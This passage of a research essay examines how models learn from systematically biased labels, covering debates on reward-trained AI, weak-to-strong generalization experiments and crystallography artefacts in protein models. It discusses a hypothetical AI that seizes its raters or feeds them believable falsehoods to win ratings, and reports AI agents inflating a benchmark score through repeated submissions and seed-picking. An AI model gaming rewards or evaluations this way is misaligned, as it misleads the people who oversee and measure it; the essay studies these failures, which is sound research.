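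This is true of the best predictor, and it follows from the same mathematics as the average-label result. But training would approach the best predictor given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. The description-length calculation shows that with limited data, a learner that favors simple rules may do better to treat some predictable errors as exceptions.

Item 20 also applies only to a system that perfectly learns and maximises the rewards that humans assign. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with Eli Tyre, John Wentworth points out that this is compatible with a much better outcome, in which developers train an AI on examples of happy and unhappy people, ask it for more of the happy kind, and get what they wanted. Yudkowsky does not expect that to work, but item 20 alone doesn't rule it out, because it doesn't establish that training would produce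 a system that pursues the labels.

Wentworth's own argument tries to fill this gap. It separates what an AI understands from what it aims at. An AI might contain a concept of happiness much like a human's, and Wentworth thinks it probably would, even if it trained on no labelled examples. It might also contain a planning process that takes some concept as its target. Wentworth expects training on ratings to make that target the AI's concept of the rating process, with the concept of happiness left unused for planning. (Yudkowsky, according to Wentworth, would doubt that the AI even had a human-like concept of happiness.)

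Tyre objected that training would penalise the obvious disasters. If developers put the AI in a simulation where it could lock the raters into suits that force them to press "approve", it would get a terrible rating for doing so and would presumably learn not to. Wentworth replied that an AI aiming at ratings would behave well in the simulation because its actual ratings come from the real raters, who would mark it down for locking up the simulated ones. Outside the simulation, the raters it could lock up are the ones whose ratings count, so the same aim now favours locking them up. The AI needs only an accurate model of how its training works to behave this way, not a long-range plan to deceive anyone.

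The scenario assumes an AI with explicit goals and detailed knowledge of its own situation, and Wentworth bases it on a mental model, without experimental support. The phrase "the rating process" is also ambiguous. Wentworth lists several things the AI's concept might refer to, including what a person would conclude from certain snapshots of the world, the judgments of the actual people in a building somewhere, and the entries in the software that records their votes. These could all match throughout training, so the labels may not determine whether a model has learned the quantity or the measurement process, or which part of the process it has learned.

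### What training learns first

Tyre's main reply was that an AI might form simple concerns before it has a detailed picture of its raters. Early in training, it would get separate lessons, such as that stabbing people is bad and that shooting them is bad, and it might generalise these to a dislike of violating people's bodies.

Tyre recognised that this hope requires a particular amount of generalisation. An AI that generalised too little might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but treat birch-handled ones as a workaround, while one that generalised too much would treat every lesson as more evidence about the raters and lose the plain meaning of the individual examples.

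Wentworth replied that simple built-in urges can point a system directly towards good behaviour, but that, roughly, a system is generally intelligent mostly to the extent that it plans using concepts. Tyre was unconvinced, because GPT-4, then a recent model, seemed fairly general but was probably closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. They agreed that humans combine urges and planning. Wentworth thought an AI's motives would probably depend less on urges than human motives do, particularly if training continued for a while after the AI became very capable.

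Neither had a measurement of what a network learns first, but a small model shows when Tyre's ordering would hold. As before, let the label be y = q + b, the target quantity plus a systematic error, and suppose the two are independent, each averages zero, and each has its own feature in the input. The first feature is *a* times *q* and the second is *c* times *b*. The numbers *a* and *c* represent how easily the model can extract each one. If a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and reduces its average squared error in very small steps, then after training time *t* it has learned these fractions:

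quantity: 1 − exp(−a² V(q) t)

systematic error: 1 − exp(−c² V(b) t)

V(q) and V(b) are the variances of the quantity and the error. The model learns a signal sooner if it varies more or is easier to extract. The table sets V(q) = 1, V(b) = 0.25 and a = 1, so the errors are typically half as large as the variation in quality.

| How easily the model can extract the error (c) | Error learned when the quantity is 50% learned | Error learned when the quantity is 95% learned |
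|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 17% |
| 1 | 16% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 94% | over 99% |

Tyre's ordering holds in the first two rows, where the error is subtle, and a theory of the raters' psychology presumably belongs there. But many errors are easier to detect than the quantity they distort. A model can detect an answer's length more easily than its quality, so the long-answer rater's habit belongs near the bottom of the table. What a model learns early protects the target quantity only if it is about that quantity, and in this case the model learns the habit before it has learned much about quality.

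In deep networks, *a* and *c* change during training because the network builds its own features. The formula is therefore useful for identifying which conditions matter, but not for predicting what any particular language model will learn.

The same model also applies when the labels contain no errors. Suppose one feature tracks the truth, another tracks what a person would believe, and the two always agree in training. If the belief feature is three times as strong, meaning three times as easy to extract, gradient descent from zero ends with 90% of its answer coming from belief and 10% from truth, because each feature's share is proportional to the square of its strength. Training can therefore produce a mixture of a translator and a simulator that looks perfect as long as belief and truth agree. When they differ, the mixture's answer to a yes-or-no question would usually match belief.

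This may also help explain why the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on identical data disagreed about the best answers when their pretraining seeds differed. Pretraining affects which features a model can easily extract, and those features could vary between runs. Their experiment did not test that explanation directly.

### Davis on the limits of limit arguments

Zack Davis, a writer on AI alignment, developed the case for optimism in a dialogue between two fictional characters. Wentworth later wrote some of the pessimist's replies, but warned that they did not always match Wentworth's own views.

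Davis's optimist accepted that if someone searched every possible program for the one that caused the most presses of a reward button, the winner would care only about the button. But nobody trains language models that way. Developers pretrain on a large body of text, adjust the result using human feedback, regularise it (add penalties that discourage large or drastic changes) and stop early. Davis argued that these details could make a big difference, and that what they produce is an empirical question, which a theorem about perfect learning and perfect maximisation does not settle. Davis also thought language models looked more like the second of Christiano's two machines, since most of their abilities come from learning to write as people do.

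The pessimist replied that the $100 bribe is not hard to understand. A learner with anything like a human sense of simplicity could work out that a person might take the money, and a model trained on the internet has read plenty about bribery. Davis answered that explaining bribery when asked is different from trying to obtain reward. This matches Wentworth's own distinction between having a concept and aiming at it, so a model's knowledge of human weakness does not by itself show which of Christiano's machines it resembles.

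Davis is right that the details matter, but two of those listed give less protection than they might seem to. Developers who use early stopping commonly stop training when the loss on held-out labels no longer improves. If those labels contain the same systematic error as the training labels, learning the error improves the held-out loss, so developers continue training. They would need a reference measurement to stop at the right moment.

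A penalty on large weights removes whichever signal is weak, which could be the rater's error or the quality of the answer. In the linear model, with a penalty strength of 0.25, the trained model keeps 80% of the quantity. It keeps only 20% of an error that is hard to extract (c = 0.5), but 94% of one that is easy to extract (c = 4).

Pretraining is harder to assess. The pessimist in the dialogue argued that it makes raters' errors easier to exploit, while Davis argued that it keeps the final system close to human-like behaviour. Both effects could be real. One participant complained that the pessimist's point means little without numbers, since optimists never claimed that pretraining has no effect on exploitation.

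Davis also asked why GPT-4 didn't bribe or threaten its raters if it could think of doing so. Wentworth answered, in character, that these tactics wouldn't work. Raters know the model can't pay them. The model would do better to repeat a falsehood the raters already believe, or to supply detailed citations that nobody has time to check. Such errors are hard for developers to notice, and an evaluation based on more ratings from similar people would miss them. This weakens the argument from current models' good behaviour, but it also makes the pessimistic view hard to refute with ordinary evaluations. Wentworth proposed judging models against something better than their training labels.

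Christiano wrote in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that a large fraction of the optimists among machine-learning researchers seemed to expect sufficiently smart models, given some suitable strategy, to report their beliefs honestly instead of learning to game the loss. The discussion of *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* suggests that the intended generalisation is most plausible for a mapping from an AI's internal vocabulary into ordinary language, which may carry over to new cases better than correct decisions would. If so, developers could train a model to report facts, check that this works, and use the reports to help supervise its decisions.

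Clymer (2023) describes a related strategy, in which developers train only on examples they are confident about and rely on the model to generalise to the rest. A high score on harder examples would not prove that the strategy had worked, because a model that imitates a human could also do well on all but the ones that fool people. To find out whether the model makes the mistakes a person would make, experimenters need questions that they can answer correctly but the labeller reliably gets wrong.

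## Experiments with deliberately flawed supervisors

When the labeller is a person, experimenters have difficulty finding questions that they can answer but the labeller gets wrong, because they may well share the labeller's mistakes. It is easier to use a small, inaccurate model as the supervisor. Researchers can have it label questions whose answers they already know, then train a larger model, the student, on those labels. They use the correct answers only in testing, as the reference measurement.

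Using a trained model as the supervisor is a harder test than adding random noise to the labels. The model computes each label from the input, so it normally gives the same input the same label every time. In the notation y = q + b(x) + ε, all of its errors belong to b(x), even those that came from accidents of its small training set. A student with unlimited data and enough flexibility would copy all of them. Real students have limited data, so which errors they copy depends on how easily they can learn them.

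### OpenAI's weak-to-strong study

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reported the founding experiment. The team used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. They converted 22 public language datasets into yes-or-no questions, and also used chess puzzles with the best next move as the answer and comparisons from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

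For each task they trained a small model on correct labels for one part of the data, had it label another part, and trained a larger model on the result. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and called this its ceiling. Their main metric is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student no better than its supervisor and 1 for a student that matches its ceiling, the accuracy it reaches when trained on correct labels. In a side experiment on photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with an accuracy of 56.6%. One student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so its PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%. A weaker student reached 60.7% on AlexNet's labels, but its ceiling was 63.7%,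 so its PGR was about 58%. A high PGR therefore means that a student achieved much of the gain over its supervisor that correct labels would have given it, even if its accuracy is low.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely. On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with tiny supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. In chess, they recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, they usually recovered around 10% and almost never more than 20%.

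The reward-modelling experiment also can't test whether a student overcomes the human raters' own errors, because the "correct" label is the answer a rater preferred. A student with a PGR of 1 would have learned the raters' choices, including any preference for long answers. The experiment tests only whether the student can overcome a small model's errors in predicting those choices.

### Early stopping and the confidence loss

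In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell well before it had been through the data once. The student was learning the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising examples, since it had not seen any example twice.

On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point as judged by the correct answers gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than choosing the stopping point using the supervisor's labels on held-out questions. These differences measure the weakness of early stopping, which Davis's optimist relied on in part. Stronger weight decay and dropout, two common forms of regularisation, did not significantly improve PGR.

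Burns and colleagues had more success with a confidence loss, which mixes the student's own opinion into its training target:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's current answer

The student's current answer counts as 0 or 1, and α is the weight it gets in the training target. Over the first fifth of training, α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 90% and a large student leans towards "no". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9, or about 23%, which is still a "no". Once α exceeds 0.5, even a completely certain supervisor can't move the target across 50%. The supervisor has the most influence early in training, when the student is learning what the task is.

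With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In some other settings, such as when the supervisor and student were close in size, it helped little or hurt performance. The method relies on the student's early predictions being better than the supervisor's labels. If the student has learned a mistake by the time α is high, the loss will reinforce it.

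### The same error rate with different errors

The most informative results for this question are in an appendix, where the team kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed which labels were wrong.

One of these experiments used science questions, each represented by many numerical features taken from a language model. The supervisor was a linear classifier that received only some of the features. The student was the same kind of classifier but received all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right.

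The team then took correct labels and flipped them at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these was much more accurate than its labels, as Rolnick and colleagues' networks had been. The team also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the flips. This is a small example of the average-label result, since the student removed the random flips, ε, and kept the supervisor's own errors, b(x).

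In a second set of experiments, the team returned to the language datasets and flipped labels on the longest questions, the shortest, a random selection, or those that a well-trained strong model found easiest or hardest. The error rate always matched a real supervisor's. Students learned the errors much faster when the longest questions were mislabeled than when the errors came from a small model. With a small model's errors, students often really improved for a while before they began copying them. With random flips, they often kept improving throughout. The simple linear model of training predicts this order.

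In the extreme case, the team gave every question an extra sentence stating the supervisor's opinion. That sentence comes from the measurement process, and a student can match the labels perfectly just by reading it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

These results make the headline figures harder to apply to human raters. The students' pretraining data included a great deal of human writing, but nothing comparable about the errors of small language models. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be good at predicting what people think and say, so copying a human supervisor may be easier than copying a small model. Human errors are presumably still harder to predict than a label written into the question. Where they fall between those two cases is unknown, and this matters because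 PGR ranged from almost nothing to well over half between them.

### How much of the student's error is copied

Alex Turner also cited this study in the argument over label noise, because larger students kept improving under the same supervisor. John Wentworth drew the opposite conclusion from its charts. For a language task, he roughly estimated that the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and that the student agrees with it in 90% of those cases and in about 70% of the cases where it is wrong.

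| Share of all questions | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student agrees | 54% (student right) | 28% (student wrong) |
| Student disagrees | 6% (student wrong) | 12% (student right) |

The student is wrong on 34% of questions, and both the student and its supervisor are wrong on 28%. Wentworth attributed all of these shared errors to the student having learned the supervisor's errors, and concluded that copying was already the main obstacle to better performance.

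Turner replied that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes, as the study found. Burns and colleagues call this surprising because larger students have more capacity to imitate the supervisor and training rewards them for doing so.

Another participant pointed out a flaw in Wentworth's attribution. Some questions are hard for every model, so two models trained entirely on correct labels would also share mistakes. If the supervisor and student are the same size, they will make nearly the same predictions whatever labels the student is trained on, so their agreement isn't evidence of copying. The objection also weakens Turner's reply, because a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor on a yes-or-no question must be right. Agreement on the supervisor's errors could therefore fall with model size simply because larger models are more accurate.

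Later work confirms that separately built models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models tended to have more correlated errors.

Training the strong model on correct labels and counting its errors on the questions the supervisor gets wrong would settle the matter. The agreement charts don't show that count, but the overall accuracy of this ceiling model gives a rough bound. It averaged 82% on a subset of the language tasks. If that figure applied to Wentworth's example, which uses a different mix of tasks, the ceiling model would be wrong on 18% of questions. If the supervisor also got all of those wrong, the flawed labels would account for only 10 of the 28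 points. If the two models' errors were unrelated, about 7 points would overlap by chance and the flawed labels would account for 21. Wentworth's figure is therefore probably too high, but copying or something like it is still a large part of the student's error.

These experiments need a control because wrong labels can make a student worse in general without teaching it any particular mistake. Researchers could train the same strong model on labels with an equal number of errors, made by flipping labels at random. Those labels would do the same general damage but contain no pattern to copy. If the flawed supervisor's student made more errors than this control on the questions where the supervisor is weak, the extra errors would be copied ones. Alternatively, researchers could train two identical students under two supervisors that are equally accurate but fail on different questions, and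 check whether each student's errors match those of its own supervisor.

Comparisons like these have to allow for chance agreement, which depends on accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong, and the expected agreement assumes that their errors are independent. In Wentworth's example the observed agreement is 82% and the expected agreement is 53%, so k is about 0.62. That is well above chance, but we can't infer copying from it without comparing it with the value for the supervisor and the ceiling model. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for the models' probabilities and, on questions with more than two options,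 which wrong answer each model gives.

The appendix experiments are stronger evidence than the agreement figures that students copy their supervisors. Changing only the kind of error the supervisor made, while holding its accuracy constant, changed what the student learned.

### Theories of how a student beats its teacher

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. Theory had already pointed to disagreement. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) ties a student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises results of this type as

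student error ≤ teacher error − (misfit − δ)

where the misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and δ is a remainder that has to be small for the bound to be useful.

It may seem odd that failing to fit the labels should help. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for linear learners with squared error. Suppose a student can represent only certain functions and, with unlimited data, finds the one closest to the teacher's labels. Split the teacher's error into a part *i* that the student can represent and a part *o* that it can't. Let A be the error the student would make even with correct labels. Then, in mean squared terms,

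teacher error = |i|² + |o|²

student error = |i|² + A

The student reproduces all of *i* and none of *o*, so it has a lower error than its teacher when |o|² is larger than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 when the large error lies outside what the student can represent and 6 when it does not.

A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value to a particular student. A rater's bonus for length belongs to *i* for any student that can represent length, and nearly every language model can. Under this theory, such a student would inherit the whole bonus, regardless of its other abilities.

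Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data isn't enough to determine whether a student has improved on its teacher. Let u, z and v be three coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The teacher's label is 2u + z + v, and the student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. If the truth is u/2 + v, the teacher's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. If the truth is −u/2 − v, the teacher's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25. The student is worse than its teacher in the first case and better in the second, even though the inputs, the teacher's labels and the trained student are identical in both. A developer needs some correct labels to tell the two cases apart, but may not need many. Choosing the best weighting of several teachers requires estimating fewer unknown quantities than there are teachers, regardless of the student's size.

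A student that can represent the teacher's errors may still avoid learning them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations by whether they rely on a more capable student, stronger or different regularisation, or early stopping. It adds the number of teacher-labelled examples, since too many can remove the student's gain over its teacher. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyse a student that learns a task's easy features from its teacher and gets the hard ones from its pretraining. OpenAI's team hoped for something similar, with the labels only indicating which of its existing abilities the student should use.

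In theory, a student model's gains over its teacher can be large. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find cases where the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, and others with no improvement. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that a student's error can shrink at the best possible rate as data grow, even when its teacher's doesn't shrink at all. Both papers study networks with fixed random features, where only the final layer learns. The teachers are trained to fit the truth but do so imperfectly, unlike a rater who consistently prefers something else.

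Other results show limits to this improvement. In Oh, Song and Yun's *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with plenty of data corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can make it worse. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues derive a bound in which the student also improves early, then plateaus at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias. They also tested hundreds of language model checkpoints and found that the ability to surpass a weak supervisor appeared abruptly during pretraining.

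### Changing the supervisor's bias

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, varied the supervisor's systematic error directly. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land, but a minority of images reverse this pattern. A supervisor trained on it tends to use the background to help identify the bird. The team could change the minority's share in both the supervisor's training images and the images it labelled for the student.

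Their theory covers a regression problem of the same form. Write m for the minority share in the teacher's data, m′ for its share in the student's, and assume a test set split evenly between the groups. In the simplest case, where the two models represent group membership in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of labels, their expected errors are proportional to

teacher: p + r(½ − m)²

student: 1 + r(m′ − m)²

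Here *p* (at least 2) measures how complicated the teacher's representation is, and *r* measures how far apart the groups are. With *p* = 2, *r* = 20 and *m* = 0.4, the teacher's error is 2.2. If the student's images have the same mix, the student's error is 1. If only 10% of them come from the minority, the student's error is 2.8, and adding more labels will not bring it below the teacher's.

This happens because a fitted function is most reliable near the middle of the data it was fitted to. When the student's images have a different mix from the teacher's training images, the teacher labels them less reliably, and its errors are consistent enough for the student to learn. In this model, the teacher's errors come from random noise in its own training labels. Once the teacher is trained, that noise becomes systematic error in the labels it gives the student.

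Experiments on four image datasets showed the same pattern. When the teacher had learned from skewed data, students were more accurate than the teacher on average if their own images had the same skew. This gain shrank as the students' images became more balanced, and because the teacher stayed the same, the students must have become less accurate. Balancing presumably gave the students more of the images that the teacher mislabelled, even though it is a standard remedy for this kind of bias.

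Liu and colleagues then retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher was trained on skewed data and the student on balanced images, retraining helped more by avoiding the teacher's worst labels than by correcting them. Part of the benefit came from dropping minority images, which brought the group proportions closer to those in the teacher's training data.

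More recent methods try to identify which labels are wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to select which weak labels to trust. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 report from Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the whole problem to nine AI agents. The student had about four billion parameters and the supervisor half a billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

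One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates the supervisor's two error rates separately for each example, from features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether its label matches the strong model's prediction. It then combines the label with that prediction, weighting them by how reliable the supervisor seems. Labels alone can't determine error rates that vary freely with the input, so the method also has to assume that the strong model's predictions before training are informative where the supervisor fails.

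That assumption did not always hold. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on a much larger model with Anthropic's production data, the score improved by half a point, which is within the noise. They blamed the larger model's initial preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels, and suspected that a better way of asking for them would help. The agents' best method worked on new mathematics and coding datasets, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code.

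The 0.97 is also inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others picked the test questions they were least sure of, submitted each possible answer in turn, and kept whichever raised the score.

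## Crystallography and the marks left by solving a structure

Burns and colleagues could choose their supervisor's errors because they had built the supervisor. In most sciences, people designed the measurement process long before anyone trained a network on its results. Protein crystallography is a good place to look for the effects of that process because crystallographers have described each step in detail.

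A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, which come in 20 common kinds. All residues contribute nearly the same atoms to the chain's backbone, but each kind has a different side chain. The order of the residues is the protein's sequence, and the shape of the folded chain is its structure. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) holds more than 200,000 experimental structures. AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, learned from the PDB to predict structures from sequences.

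### From crystal to database entry

Crystallographers start by growing a crystal, in which vast numbers of copies of the protein line up in a regular pattern. Many proteins don't crystallise, and floppy ones are especially difficult, so researchers sometimes trim loose parts off the chain first. Crystallography therefore selects for rigid proteins and rigid parts of proteins.

They then cool the crystal with liquid nitrogen to about 100 K (−173 °C), because X-rays damage proteins. Cooling makes crystals roughly a hundred times more tolerant of this damage, according to the review *Advances in methods for atomic resolution macromolecular structure determination*. *Mapping the conformational landscape of a dynamic enzyme* reports that more than 95% of crystal structures come from crystals this cold.

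Next, the crystallographers send an X-ray beam through the crystal, and a detector records the resulting pattern of spots. They need both the spots' brightness and the phases, which describe how the scattered waves line up with each other, but the detector doesn't record the phases. A common solution, called molecular replacement, is to take starting phases from the known structure of a similar protein. An old database entry can therefore influence a new one before anyone has built the new model.

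Software uses the brightness and phases to compute an electron density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the protein's electrons are. The map is an average of between a million and a million billion copies of the protein. Where the copies differ, the density is smeared out or too faint to see.

Finally, the crystallographers fit a model of the chain into the map, using the sequence, which they already know. Refinement software adjusts the positions of the atoms to minimise, roughly,

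misfit to the diffraction data + w × departure from standard geometry

where *w* sets the weight of the second term. Standard geometry means the usual lengths of chemical bonds and the usual angles between them. Software needs this term because many crystals yield fewer observations than the model has adjustable numbers, as *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors* (2024) explains.

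In an invented example, the diffraction data alone give a bond length of 1.50 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), give or take 0.04 Å, while the standard value is 1.46 Å with a tolerance of 0.02 Å. If the software weights each value by the inverse square of its uncertainty, the refined length is 1.468 Å, four-fifths of the way to the standard value. If the data were accurate to 0.01 Å, it would be 1.492 Å. This pull towards the standard value makes refined bonds more alike than real ones, particularly when the data are poor.

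Refinement produces a list of atomic coordinates, which goes into the database and is the label AlphaFold2 trained on. In the notation y = M(q, x, u), *q* is the protein's shape under working conditions, *x* is its sequence and *y* is the fitted model. The geometry term makes M depend directly on the sequence, because the standard values for some amino acids, such as proline and glycine, differ slightly from those for the others.

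### What cooling changes

Fraser and colleagues (2011) analysed data for 30 proteins and found that cooling changed the range of positions occupied by more than 35% of side chains. They concluded that structural databases are biased toward "smaller, overpacked, and unrealistically unique models" (abstract reproduced in Technology Networks, *Accessing protein conformational ensembles using room-temperature X-ray crystallography*).

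Part of the cause is mechanical. As a crystal cools, its repeating units shrink more than the proteins inside them, so neighbouring molecules press closer together and block some positions. *Determining biomolecular structures near room temperature using X-ray crystallography* gives this explanation and adds that crystallographers fit most cold data with a single conformation, meaning one position for each atom. They often don't model weaker density that might indicate a second position.

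A protein may need the missing positions to work. In a 2009 study of the enzyme proline isomerase, the structure at 100 K showed one position for most side chains, while the structure at 277 K, just above freezing, showed a series of alternative positions. Experiments with mutated versions showed that the enzyme needed these alternatives to work. Cooling can also add features to a structure. *Some Like It Hot* mentions rings of water molecules that surround the small protein crambin at 100 K and disappear at 200 K.

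Fraser and colleagues' figure counts the side chains whose range of positions changed, so it may include many changes too small to matter. Still, nearly all the crystals were cold, so any part of the change that follows from the sequence is systematic error. More cold structures will not average it out, and testing on held-out cold structures will not reveal it. Room-temperature crystallography provides a reference measurement, but only for a small share of proteins.

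### ProteinMPNN and two hundredths of an ångström

ProteinMPNN, a network from the University of Washington, does the reverse of AlphaFold2. It takes a protein backbone and predicts a sequence likely to fold into it, a task called inverse folding. Researchers use it to design new proteins. The label is the sequence, which biologists usually know with near certainty, so any mark left by refinement is in the input backbone.

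In *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (2022), Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues compared several versions of the network using about 19,700 high-resolution structures. They measured sequence recovery, the percentage of residues for which the network chooses the same amino acid as the natural protein. They trained each version once on the recorded coordinates and once with random noise added to them. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 Å, little more than 1% of a typical bond length. They then tested the networks, with no noise added, on held-out PDB structures and on 5,000 structures that AlphaFold had predicted with high confidence.

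| Version of the network | PDB structures: trained without noise | PDB structures: trained with noise | AlphaFold structures: trained without noise | AlphaFold structures: trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.2% | 40.1% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| With distances between backbone atoms | 49.0% | 46.1% | 45.7% | 47.4% |
| Final version | 50.8% | 47.9% | 46.9% | 48.5% |

Adding noise during training lowered the final version's sequence recovery by 2.9 percentage points on PDB structures and raised it by 1.6 points on AlphaFold structures. Dauparas and colleagues suggest that refinement "may impart some memory of amino acid identity in the backbone coordinates". A network trained on exact coordinates could use these traces to predict amino acids. Noise would blur the traces, and AlphaFold's structures would lack them.

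The other rows of the table support part of this. The baseline network, which received backbone angles and the distances between one atom per residue, did equally well on PDB and AlphaFold structures. Without noise, adding distances between the individual backbone atoms raised recovery by 7.8 points on PDB structures but only 4.3 on AlphaFold structures. With noise, it raised recovery by 6.0 points on both. So most of what the network gained from these distances carried over to AlphaFold structures, but a small part worked only on PDB structures and did harm elsewhere. Noise had almost the same effect in all three versions that used the distances, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

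The extra information may have come from the geometry term in refinement, but the numbers don't show that it did. A bulky side chain might instead physically push the backbone by a few hundredths of an ångström, and AlphaFold might fail to reproduce such small shifts. In that case, the network trained without noise would have learned real chemistry, and noise would have removed it. Both explanations predict the pattern in the table. Dauparas (2022), the version published in *Science*, still says only that refinement "may" leave a memory. It also reports that recovery is very sensitive to crystallographic resolution, which fits either explanation, because sharper data reduce the influence of standard geometry and also record real shifts more accurately.

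Researchers could test the explanation by refining the same diffraction data again with identical geometry targets for every amino acid. If recovery fell on the new coordinates, the original targets would be the likely source.

The choice is easier for designers, who start from backbones that nobody has refined against a known sequence, so traces of the sequence can't help them. A network trained with 0.3 Å of noise also produced two to three times as many sequences that AlphaFold predicted would fold very close to the intended shape as networks trained with less noise did. Dauparas and colleagues think networks trained with more noise rely more on the overall fold than on local detail. AlphaFold's predictions are not an independent test, though, because it was trained on the same database. The paper's laboratory tests are independent and went well, but they compare ProteinMPNN with older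 design methods, so they can't show what the noise contributed.

### The same proteins measured in two ways

A second kind of instrument can help separate a protein's shape from the marks of crystallography. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measures proteins in solution, without a crystal, and cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) images single frozen molecules. In *Training data composition affects performance of protein structure analysis algorithms* (2022), Derry, Carpenter and Altman trained networks either on X-ray structures only or on a mixture of X-ray, NMR and cryo-EM structures, then tested them on each type separately.

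In inverse folding, both networks did better on X-ray structures than on the other types. Adding the other types to the training set improved results on NMR structures and barely changed results on X-ray structures.

The X-ray and NMR test sets contained different proteins, and researchers tend to use NMR for small ones. To rule out this difference in proteins as the whole explanation, the team compared perplexity on 21 proteins that had good structures from both methods. Perplexity measures how uncertain a network is about the correct sequence. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing evenly among the 20 amino acids, and 1 is certainty. Perplexity was higher on the NMR structure for all 21 proteins, by an average of 3.71 ± 1.63.

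This result rules out selection as the cause, but not a difference in precision. NMR structures come from noisier local measurements and give atomic positions less precisely than crystal structures do. A less precise backbone contains less information about the sequence, so any network would do worse with it, even one that had learned nothing specific to crystals.

Mixed training narrowed the gap. It could not have restored information missing from the NMR structures, so part of the original gap must have come from what the network had learned, such as relying on fine detail that is trustworthy only in X-ray structures. The gap that remained may be due to imprecision. The mixed set was also larger, but the extra examples made almost no difference on X-ray structures, so size alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

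Some details fit a difference between crystals and solution. Lysine, for example, was among the amino acids whose recovery on NMR structures improved most with mixed training. Its long, flexible side chain usually sits on the protein's surface, where crystal packing would affect it most.

Derry and colleagues found a similar benefit in a second task, scoring how close a proposed structure is to the real one. Here the two training sets were about the same size, and the mixed one contained 287 X-ray, 42 NMR and 4 cryo-EM structures. The network trained on the mixed set did better on 26 of the 28 test proteins, including many that crystallographers had solved. In a third task, finding the residues that carry out an enzyme's chemistry, the network trained only on X-ray structures did slightly better. The team suspects this task needs very precise positions. They call their results preliminary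 and recommend choosing training structures to suit the task.

Discarding X-ray structures to balance the types made results worse on both X-ray and NMR tests, because the additional examples were more useful for training the networks than an even mix.

### Training on AlphaFold's predictions

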